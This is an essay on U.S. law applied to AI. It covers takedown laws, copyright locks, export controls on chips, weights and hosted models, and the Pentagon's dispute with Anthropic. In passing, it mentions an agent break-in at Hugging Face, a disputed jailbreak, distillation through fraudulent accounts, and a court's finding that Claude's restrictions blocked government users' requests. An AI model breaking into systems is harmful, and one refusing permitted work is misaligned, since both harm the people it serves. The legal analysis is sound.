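| Penalty for a false request | Damages, if the sender knew it was false | None in the Act |
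| Cost to a host of ignoring a valid request | Possible loss of immunity | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) keeps copyright's takedown request and the host's immunity but drops the protections for the person who posted the image. It also makes compliance a duty rather than a choice that hosts make in exchange for immunity, and the FTC can enforce that duty even against nonprofit websites. The host's financial reason to remove an image stays much the same. If its lawyer is 99% sure that a request is false and the FTC would act on one refusal in a hundred, keeping an image worth $2 to the host has an expected cost of about $5.

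Critics expect people to exploit the Take It Down Act. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" while accepting that the abuse it targets is serious. Somebody could use a false request to remove a news photograph or lawful pornography, and a small site with no night staff would probably comply before checking the request closely. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online, and the leaders of the agency that enforces it answer to the president.

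Supporters reply that an intimate picture does most of its damage in the first days. They have a strong argument against copying the counter-notice, because an abusive former partner could falsely claim consent and have the picture back online within three weeks unless the victim sued him. This justifies keeping a disputed image offline during a review, but it does not justify having no review. Without delaying removals, Congress could have required hosts to tell the person who posted the image and let them object, and it could have penalised people who knowingly send false requests.

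The first months of enforcement produced mostly letters and guidance. Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Ferguson wrote to remind 15 large companies of it, including Meta, TikTok and X. When enforcement began, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It also told platforms to make requests easy to track, for instance by giving each one a report number. In September it published advice for victims whose images were still up after 48 hours (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). NCOSE, a campaign group against sexual exploitation, celebrated the first seizures of web domains under the Act (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*). The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which distributed AI-made sexual images.

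These steps do not show how many requests are false or how many valid ones hosts ignore. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. The Act requires none of this, so the public may have to rely on voluntary reports to learn whether the critics were right. Copyright researchers had the same problem, and their best data came from the few companies that chose to share notices.

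On 20 May the FTC also warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools about their lack of a process for removing images from their platforms (FTC). Such a process is all that this part of the Act allows the FTC to demand. A nudify service that gives its customer a picture and publishes nothing may have nothing to take down. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, and the same tool can make a slightly different fake in seconds.

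Minnesota has tried to ban the nudify tools themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but considers the law badly overbroad and clearly unconstitutional.

### Faces and voices

Lawmakers have proposed similar rules for imitations that are not sexual. The NO FAKES bill, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give each person a federal property right in realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after the person's death. After a notice, hosts would have to remove an unauthorised copy and use digital fingerprints (codes computed from a file) to detect later uploads of the same file. The bill would also make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised copies, so it would cover some toolmakers that the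 Take It Down Act does not.

YouTube and the main record companies support the NO FAKES bill, which has not become law. Civil liberties groups object that fingerprinting can match a file but cannot determine whether a new use of it is satire. The bill sets a minimum payment for knowingly false notices, which addresses the weakness that Lenz encountered, but it has no counter-notice procedure like section 512's.

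In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to its copyright act and aimed to have it in force by 31 March 2026. Anyone could object to a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. Parody and satire would stay lawful. Copyright law is attractive for this purpose because it already lets an owner demand removal without proving damage to reputation, though it is an odd fit because nobody is the author of their own face.

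The Danish proposal would operate within the EU's Digital Services Act, which already regulates how hosts handle notices of illegal content. A host must give a user reasons for removing a post. Larger platforms must also let the user complain and must suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices. Denmark can therefore create a new right to removal without designing protections against its abuse. American lawmakers have to write those protections into each new statute, and they left them out of the Take It Down Act.

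### Digital locks and AI safety research

The 1998 Act also affects AI through Section 1201, which prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. A person can break this rule without infringing copyright. In 2001 a music industry group warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that publishing his team's research on flaws in the group's copy protection could expose them to legal action. The team withdrew the paper from a conference, sued to establish its right to publish, and presented the paper at another conference four months after withdrawing it.

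Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass locks on generative AI systems to study bias. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. They feared that a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, might count as bypassing a lock. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting this kind of research.

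The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the companies' control over their own services was mainly what stopped researchers. A company can close a researcher's account or limit the number of questions it accepts, whether or not section 1201 applies. The Office also doubted that most of the techniques bypassed a lock.

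This reasoning is sound, and the refusal does less harm than it first appears. An exemption would not have reopened any accounts or protected anyone from claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a researcher who tests a model without the developer's permission still has no firm assurance that a jailbreak is lawful. In the next round of exemptions, due in 2027, the Office will again have to consider what a copyright rule prevents, although it would be more useful to decide who should be allowed to test these systems. In March 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. A statute requiring that promise would address the actual obstacle.

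### What a takedown can reach

Notice and takedown works when the harm comes from an identifiable item on a site whose owner can delete it, and when deletion ends most of the harm. A fake picture on a large social network meets these conditions. So does a small add-on file, posted on a public site, that trains an image generator to draw a particular woman. The Take It Down Act does not require the site to remove that file, because it is not an image, but Congress could extend the Act to such files without changing the procedure.

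Dangerous capabilities do not meet the conditions for notice and takedown. If a model can explain how to break into a water company's network, that ability has no web address. The answer appears in one user's private conversation, so nobody who would object knows that it exists. Deleting it would achieve little, since the next user could get the same answer in different words. Section 512's immunity for hosts also fits badly, because it protects companies that store what users post, and a chatbot's developer produces the reply itself.

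Agents cause harm by acting, so a notice can at best stop an attack that is still under way. By the time Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken in, the attack was over. Deleting model weights from a host does not remove copies already downloaded. In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model within about a week of its limited release to researchers. Meta sent copyright notices to websites while the files spread through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author.

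One minor part of section 512 would be useful for governing AI agents. A host that wants immunity must register a contact for notices in a public directory at the Copyright Office. If frontier developers had to register in a similar directory and answer within hours, the victim of an attack could ask all of them at once whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents within about a day of starting to look, but it started three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A directory might have saved those three days, and would be more useful during an attack that was still spreading.

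## Export controls

Export controls make a company get permission before a sensitive technology goes abroad, whereas notice and takedown begins after a file has spread. That suits model weights, which a developer cannot recall. But permission depends mostly on who will receive a technology, not on whether it is safe, and the United States has repeatedly changed which parts of AI the law covers.

### How the American system works

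The State Department licenses exports of weapons. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information necessary to develop, produce or use a product.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a control list that gives each sensitive item a code and a technical definition. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. A dealer in Texas needs a licence to ship a server full of these chips to Shanghai, but not to Toronto. An ordinary keyboard is not on the list, so the dealer can send it to either city without a licence, unless the buyer is on BIS's blacklist of foreign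 organisations or the dealer knows that a missile programme will use it.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If the Texas dealer shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in Houston who has no permanent right to live in the United States, the law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a *deemed export*. The regulations don't cover published information, so a professor needs no licence to put research on a public website, even though people in Iran can read it.

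BIS can also privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect at once. According to Just Security, the 2018 Act authorises them for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and BIS has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual duty to invite public comment on new rules and from the ordinary lawsuits that companies bring against federal agencies, but a company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

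A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require proof that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, so they are easier to apply than the computer-crime laws.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon, because foreign governments could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In 1992 the government agreed with software companies to quickly approve products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

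In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a message encrypted with the weaker, 40-bit export version by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations for eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found the key to another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours. By then the US government had begun to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. Goldberg's computers would have needed 65,536 times as long to find a 56-bit key, or about 26 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

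The exclusion for published information produced stranger results. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing source code for several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. The Justice Department spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version lawfully by scanning thousands of pages of its printed source code.

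Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish a cipher he had written, and the State Department said he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it before publication. The court then withdrew the decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, letting companies export most encryption products of any key length after a single review and letting programmers post open-source code after notifying the government. The larger group never ruled, so the best-known decision against export controls on software does not bind any court.

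The rules still weakened security after their repeal, because many web servers went on supporting the weak "export-grade" ciphers so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone intercepting a connection trick many browsers and servers into using a weak 1990s key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that a related attack, Logjam, worked on 8.4% of the million most popular secure sites. Most visitors to the vulnerable sites were people the American government had never meant to expose, including Americans.

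If a government required developers to ship a deliberately weaker AI model abroad, a weakened safeguard or security feature could similarly survive in copied code long after the policy ended.

### Intrusion software

The next attempt to control software for attacking computers had a better purpose. Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control the tools for operating "intrusion software". They defined this, roughly, as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections and then takes data or changes how the computer runs.

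The controls also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and this part caused the problems. Security researchers usually show a company that its product has a serious flaw by explaining how to exploit it, and that explanation is information for developing intrusion software. The rule BIS proposed in May 2015 to apply the controls would have required a licence for every country but Canada. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, some of them just to discuss bugs with its own staff abroad. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that rewarded people for reporting flaws in phones. That July, leaked files showed that Hacking Team was still trading, and Italy had given it a broad licence under the new controls.

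BIS dropped its proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries excluded from the control information that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The drafters had defined the controlled item by what it did, so the original control also covered information that defenders need as much as attackers do.

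### Chips

Export controls on AI have mostly applied to chips. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that could both calculate and exchange data above set speeds. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but passed data to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later BIS restricted chips like the A800 too and tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, in rules that included *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS later said it meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then extended the restrictions to more equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

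The 2023 rule relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

These controls restricted Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Critics reply that the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips and train models more efficiently. Both effects seem real, so the controls' value depends largely on how long Chinese chips take to catch up.

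The US government has also offered export licences in return for a share of sales revenue. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on chips it could no longer deliver. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from Chinese sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act prohibits fees for licence applications. The government therefore arranged to collect the 25% as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

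Some officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a serious argument, but giving the US Treasury a share of the price does not strengthen it, because the share does not make the chips any less useful to an army.

Other chips reach China without any licence. Smugglers use shell companies in third countries and relabel servers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips after the first sale.

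### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that it rents rather than owns. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent a Chinese customer chips that could not lawfully be shipped to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed International of Singapore as one company suspected of doing so. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

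BIS acted without waiting for the bill to become law. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers has until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is American.

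Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked ones, or about 760 H100s. Running nonstop at top speed, these chips would need eleven weeks to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than two years for 10^26. The rule therefore obstructs the training of very large models and leaves room for smaller ones. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked data centres, which would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for running many copies of a finished one.

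The rule still depends on the movement of a chip. Under the old advice, no export occurs when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, and the new rule does not obviously change that. It is also unclear how BIS will treat arrangements made while the advice stood, since Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about their legality as contestable. A data centre that relied on the advice could argue, as the Pennsylvania chemical company did in 1973, that the government's own reading of the law had misled it.

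### Model weights

For four months in 2025, BIS also had a rule for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January, mainly set worldwide limits on chip exports. It also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, because of the exclusion for published information. As with the floppy disk and the textbook, this had an odd effect. A developer might need a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory in India but could publish them to the whole world without one. BIS could defend the exclusion by arguing that a control on public files would achieve nothing. But publishing the weights cannot be undone, and the rule did not regulate the decision to do so.

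The drafters tried to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. A closed model stayed off the list if it was less powerful than the best open model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. Fixed thresholds in export law have become outdated before. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer exceeded the government's threshold for a supercomputer, and Apple advertised it with a picture of the machine surrounded by tanks. The government soon raised the threshold. The moving threshold still had a weakness, because it was based on the computing power used for training. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers can reach similar ability with much less computing power.

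The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it and deleted 4E091, so weights are no longer a listed item. A developer could probably send the weights of its best unreleased model to an ordinary company in China without a licence, as long as the recipient was not on a blacklist and the developer knew of no military or other prohibited use. The intrusion-software entries would probably not apply, because they cover tools specially designed for that purpose, not general-purpose models.

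Few developers want to give their weights away, so the gap matters most when weights are stolen or handled carelessly. If weights were on the list, civil penalties could apply to a company whose agent copied them to a server abroad, even if nobody at the company knew. Listing weights would also burden the laboratories because of the rule on deemed exports. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule would cover employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and that American developers depend on foreign researchers. BIS could reduce this burden by licensing a whole company at once on condition that it stored its weights securely, and that condition might do more good than the listing itself.

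### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

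The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The public could not tell which account was right. If Anthropic's was, the government was objecting to ordinary defensive work, as BIS had done by accident in 2015. Security professionals asked for the controls to be lifted, arguing that they put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

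Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls Commerce's order an unprecedented use of export law because it covered the mere use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or code. Commerce also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, even though the order applied to Canadians and Danes.

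Commerce's best reply concerns *distillation*, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had put more than 16 million questions to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a rival can rebuild much of a model's ability from enough of its answers, giving access to the model starts to resemble transferring it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work out source code from a finished program, yet under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

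The analogy is a good reading of the regulations, but the danger remains. Distillation can cost far less than developing a model from scratch, and it is hard to police by nationality. Those accounts averaged fewer than 700 questions each, which a busy programmer might ask in a month. Limits on suspicious patterns of use would address the problem more directly than a rule based on nationality.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained the information necessary to build, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. This reading fits the statute better, but it would justify banning only particular answers. To ban the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. A general rule based on this reading would also have to survive the major questions doctrine.

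A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Two weeks after the letter, Commerce let named organisations use the technology again, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), though S&P Global (2026) later described the outcome as a partial reversal. A court now has little reason to rule on the theory. As with Bernstein's cipher, the government eased its restrictions before judges could settle whether it had the power to impose them, and it can make the same claim again.

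A law aimed at foreigners also did not fit the concern. If the jailbreak made Fable a weapon, an American criminal could have used it just as well. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left the flawed safeguard in place for everyone in the United States who passed the check, while keeping some of the company's own engineers from fixing it.

### The position in December 2026

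| What a company wants to do | American export rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ship advanced chips to China | Licence required |
| Ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, unless the recipient is American |
| Rent large amounts of computing power abroad to Chinese companies | Licence required for the chips |
| Send a closed model's weights abroad | No entry on the control list since November |
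| Publish a model's weights | No licence |
| Let foreigners use a hosted model | No general rule, but BIS can send a letter |

No reported export control applies to any particular frontier model, including those best at hacking. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than usual that no such control exists, because BIS does not publish its letters and the public learned of this one from Anthropic. Instead, the administration relies on a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

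"Voluntarily" needs some qualification, because in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the bureau can restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores that route. S&P Global, reporting on the hearing, also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and pointed to an AI testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The government has not published the assessment.

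Secrecy can be justified when a letter concerns one shipment to a suspected weapons laboratory, since an announcement would warn the buyer. It is much harder to justify for a product on sale to the public. Without published reasons, other developers could learn from the episode only that the government might object and that negotiation works, not what standard of safeguards would have been enough. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent process.

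Control over export policy can also shift within the government. BIS said in a press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies do not usually disclose this about their own regulations. The rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

BIS has few people to do all of this. It had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, when one officer was responsible for checking exports across Southeast Asia and Australia. Its enforcement budget is $122 million, and it has asked for $301 million. In one smuggling case in December 2025, the Justice Department said the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. BIS also added nobody to its blacklist between October 2025 and the July hearing, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures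 that S&P Global cites.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can track by serial number. The June episode suggests that a model kept on its developer's own servers is an exception, since Anthropic shut off access in an evening without inspectors. That chokepoint disappears once someone copies the weights. Chips can still be tracked after they are sold, but only if someone inspects the data centres.

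A short-staffed agency is tempted to rely on letters to well-known American companies, because the companies' lawyers do the work and enforcement takes the agency almost no effort. Finding out who really owns the customer of a data centre in Johor takes months and an officer who can travel there.

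## Emergency production powers and government contracts

Export controls let the American government stop a company from supplying a technology, while the Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly lets it make a company supply what the country needs before serving anyone else. Officials have turned to the Act twice with AI developers, first to collect safety reports and later to threaten a company that refused to drop its limits on military use. They have also used the government's power as a customer, which can cost a company far more than any penalty in the Act.

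### Priority orders, allocation and surveys

Congress passed the Act less than three months after the Korean War began. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so many times.

The power officials use most is the *priority order*. Suppose a navy contractor needs pumps from a manufacturer that has already promised its next batch to a fish farm. If the contractor's order carries a priority rating, the manufacturer must accept it and fill it first, and must put the same rating on its own orders for parts. The fish farm cannot recover damages for the delay, because the Act protects companies from liability for obeying. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine.

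*Allocation* lets the president decide how to share out materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War, officials limited the copper and aluminium that manufacturers of civilian goods could use. To control the civilian market this way, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War.

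The Act's *industry survey* power lets the government require companies to answer questions about their business. The Commerce Department has used it to study industries such as shipbuilding. The answers stay confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Wilfully refusing to answer or to fill a priority order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

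### The steel mills and later emergencies

The best-known limit on emergency power over industry comes from a case in which the president did not use the Act. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep weapons production going. The Act then included a procedure for taking property, but the government called it too cumbersome for the crisis and relied on the president's general powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, holding that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

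Congress let the property-taking power expire in 1953. It later widened the Act's definition of national defence to cover energy supplies, disaster preparation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents increasingly used the Act for non-military purposes. In January 2001 the Clinton administration ordered gas companies to keep supplying a Californian utility that they feared would not pay. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do, and a month later he invoked it to keep meat plants open. In 2022 President Biden used it to give infant formula makers priority for ingredients.

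In each of these cases the government wanted more of an existing product, or wanted it sooner. People who worry about frontier AI often want a developer to slow down, test more or hold a model back. The Act offers little for that purpose apart from its allocation power. A president could in theory ration computing power as officials once rationed copper, but the courts would probably ask whether Congress had clearly authorised this.

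### Safety reports on large models

The survey power suits AI better because it only requires companies to provide information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

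The reporting duty applied during training, so it covered models that a company had not released and might never release. Most of the older legal regimes that governments have applied to AI do not cover those models. The duty also did not depend on anyone being harmed, a sale or a false claim.

The survey's weakness was that it could only collect information. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying that models had to be safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". But the law set no such bar, so a company could have reported alarming results, released the model the next day and still complied fully. In January 2024 there was also no common standard for the tests, so officials could not easily compare developers' results.

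In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Critics argued that Congress had meant surveys to measure what industry could produce, not to supervise the safety of software, and no court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and the department never completed the rule. The Act did not change, so a later president could bring the reports back just as quickly.

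### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

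Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

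The Pentagon did not carry out the second threat, so no court has ruled on it. It would have raised a question that does not come up in the Act's usual cases, because Anthropic was willing to sell and the dispute was about terms. The regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item requested. Anthropic could have argued that both grounds applied. The Pentagon's better argument would have rested on the allocation power, which lets the president attach the conditions he thinks necessary.

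The two restrictions were only promises in a contract, which would have helped the Pentagon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the version of Claude that the military used, and could not see what the military did with it. An order would therefore have cancelled those promises without requiring any retraining. Forcing a developer to retrain its model would be a far larger step, and would invite the objection that the government was dictating what the model may express.

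An order would also have shifted some of the legal risk away from the developer. In the 1960s Hercules and other chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under rated contracts. In 1984 the makers paid $180 million to settle with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to reimburse Hercules, because the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in court, not a right to repayment. A developer forced to supply a model for autonomous weapons could probably defeat a claim for damages, but it would have to pay its own lawyers and any settlement.

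### One dispute under two laws

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon based its supply chain risk determination against Anthropic on two laws meant to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computers. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law refers to what "any person" may do. Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).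 On 9 March, Anthropic filed there and also sued in a California trial court over the 2010 law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he counted the company's statements to the press as increasing the risk. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for its speech and had given it no hearing beforehand. She noted that the day after the designation,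 Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic lost one claim before Judge Lin, which relied on the steel case to argue that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using Claude. Lin held that a few passing references to procurement laws did not prove this. A president has a much stronger legal basis for deciding what the government buys than for seizing a steel mill.

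On 25 September, the Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

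Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers who might secretly tamper with a product, and thought the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

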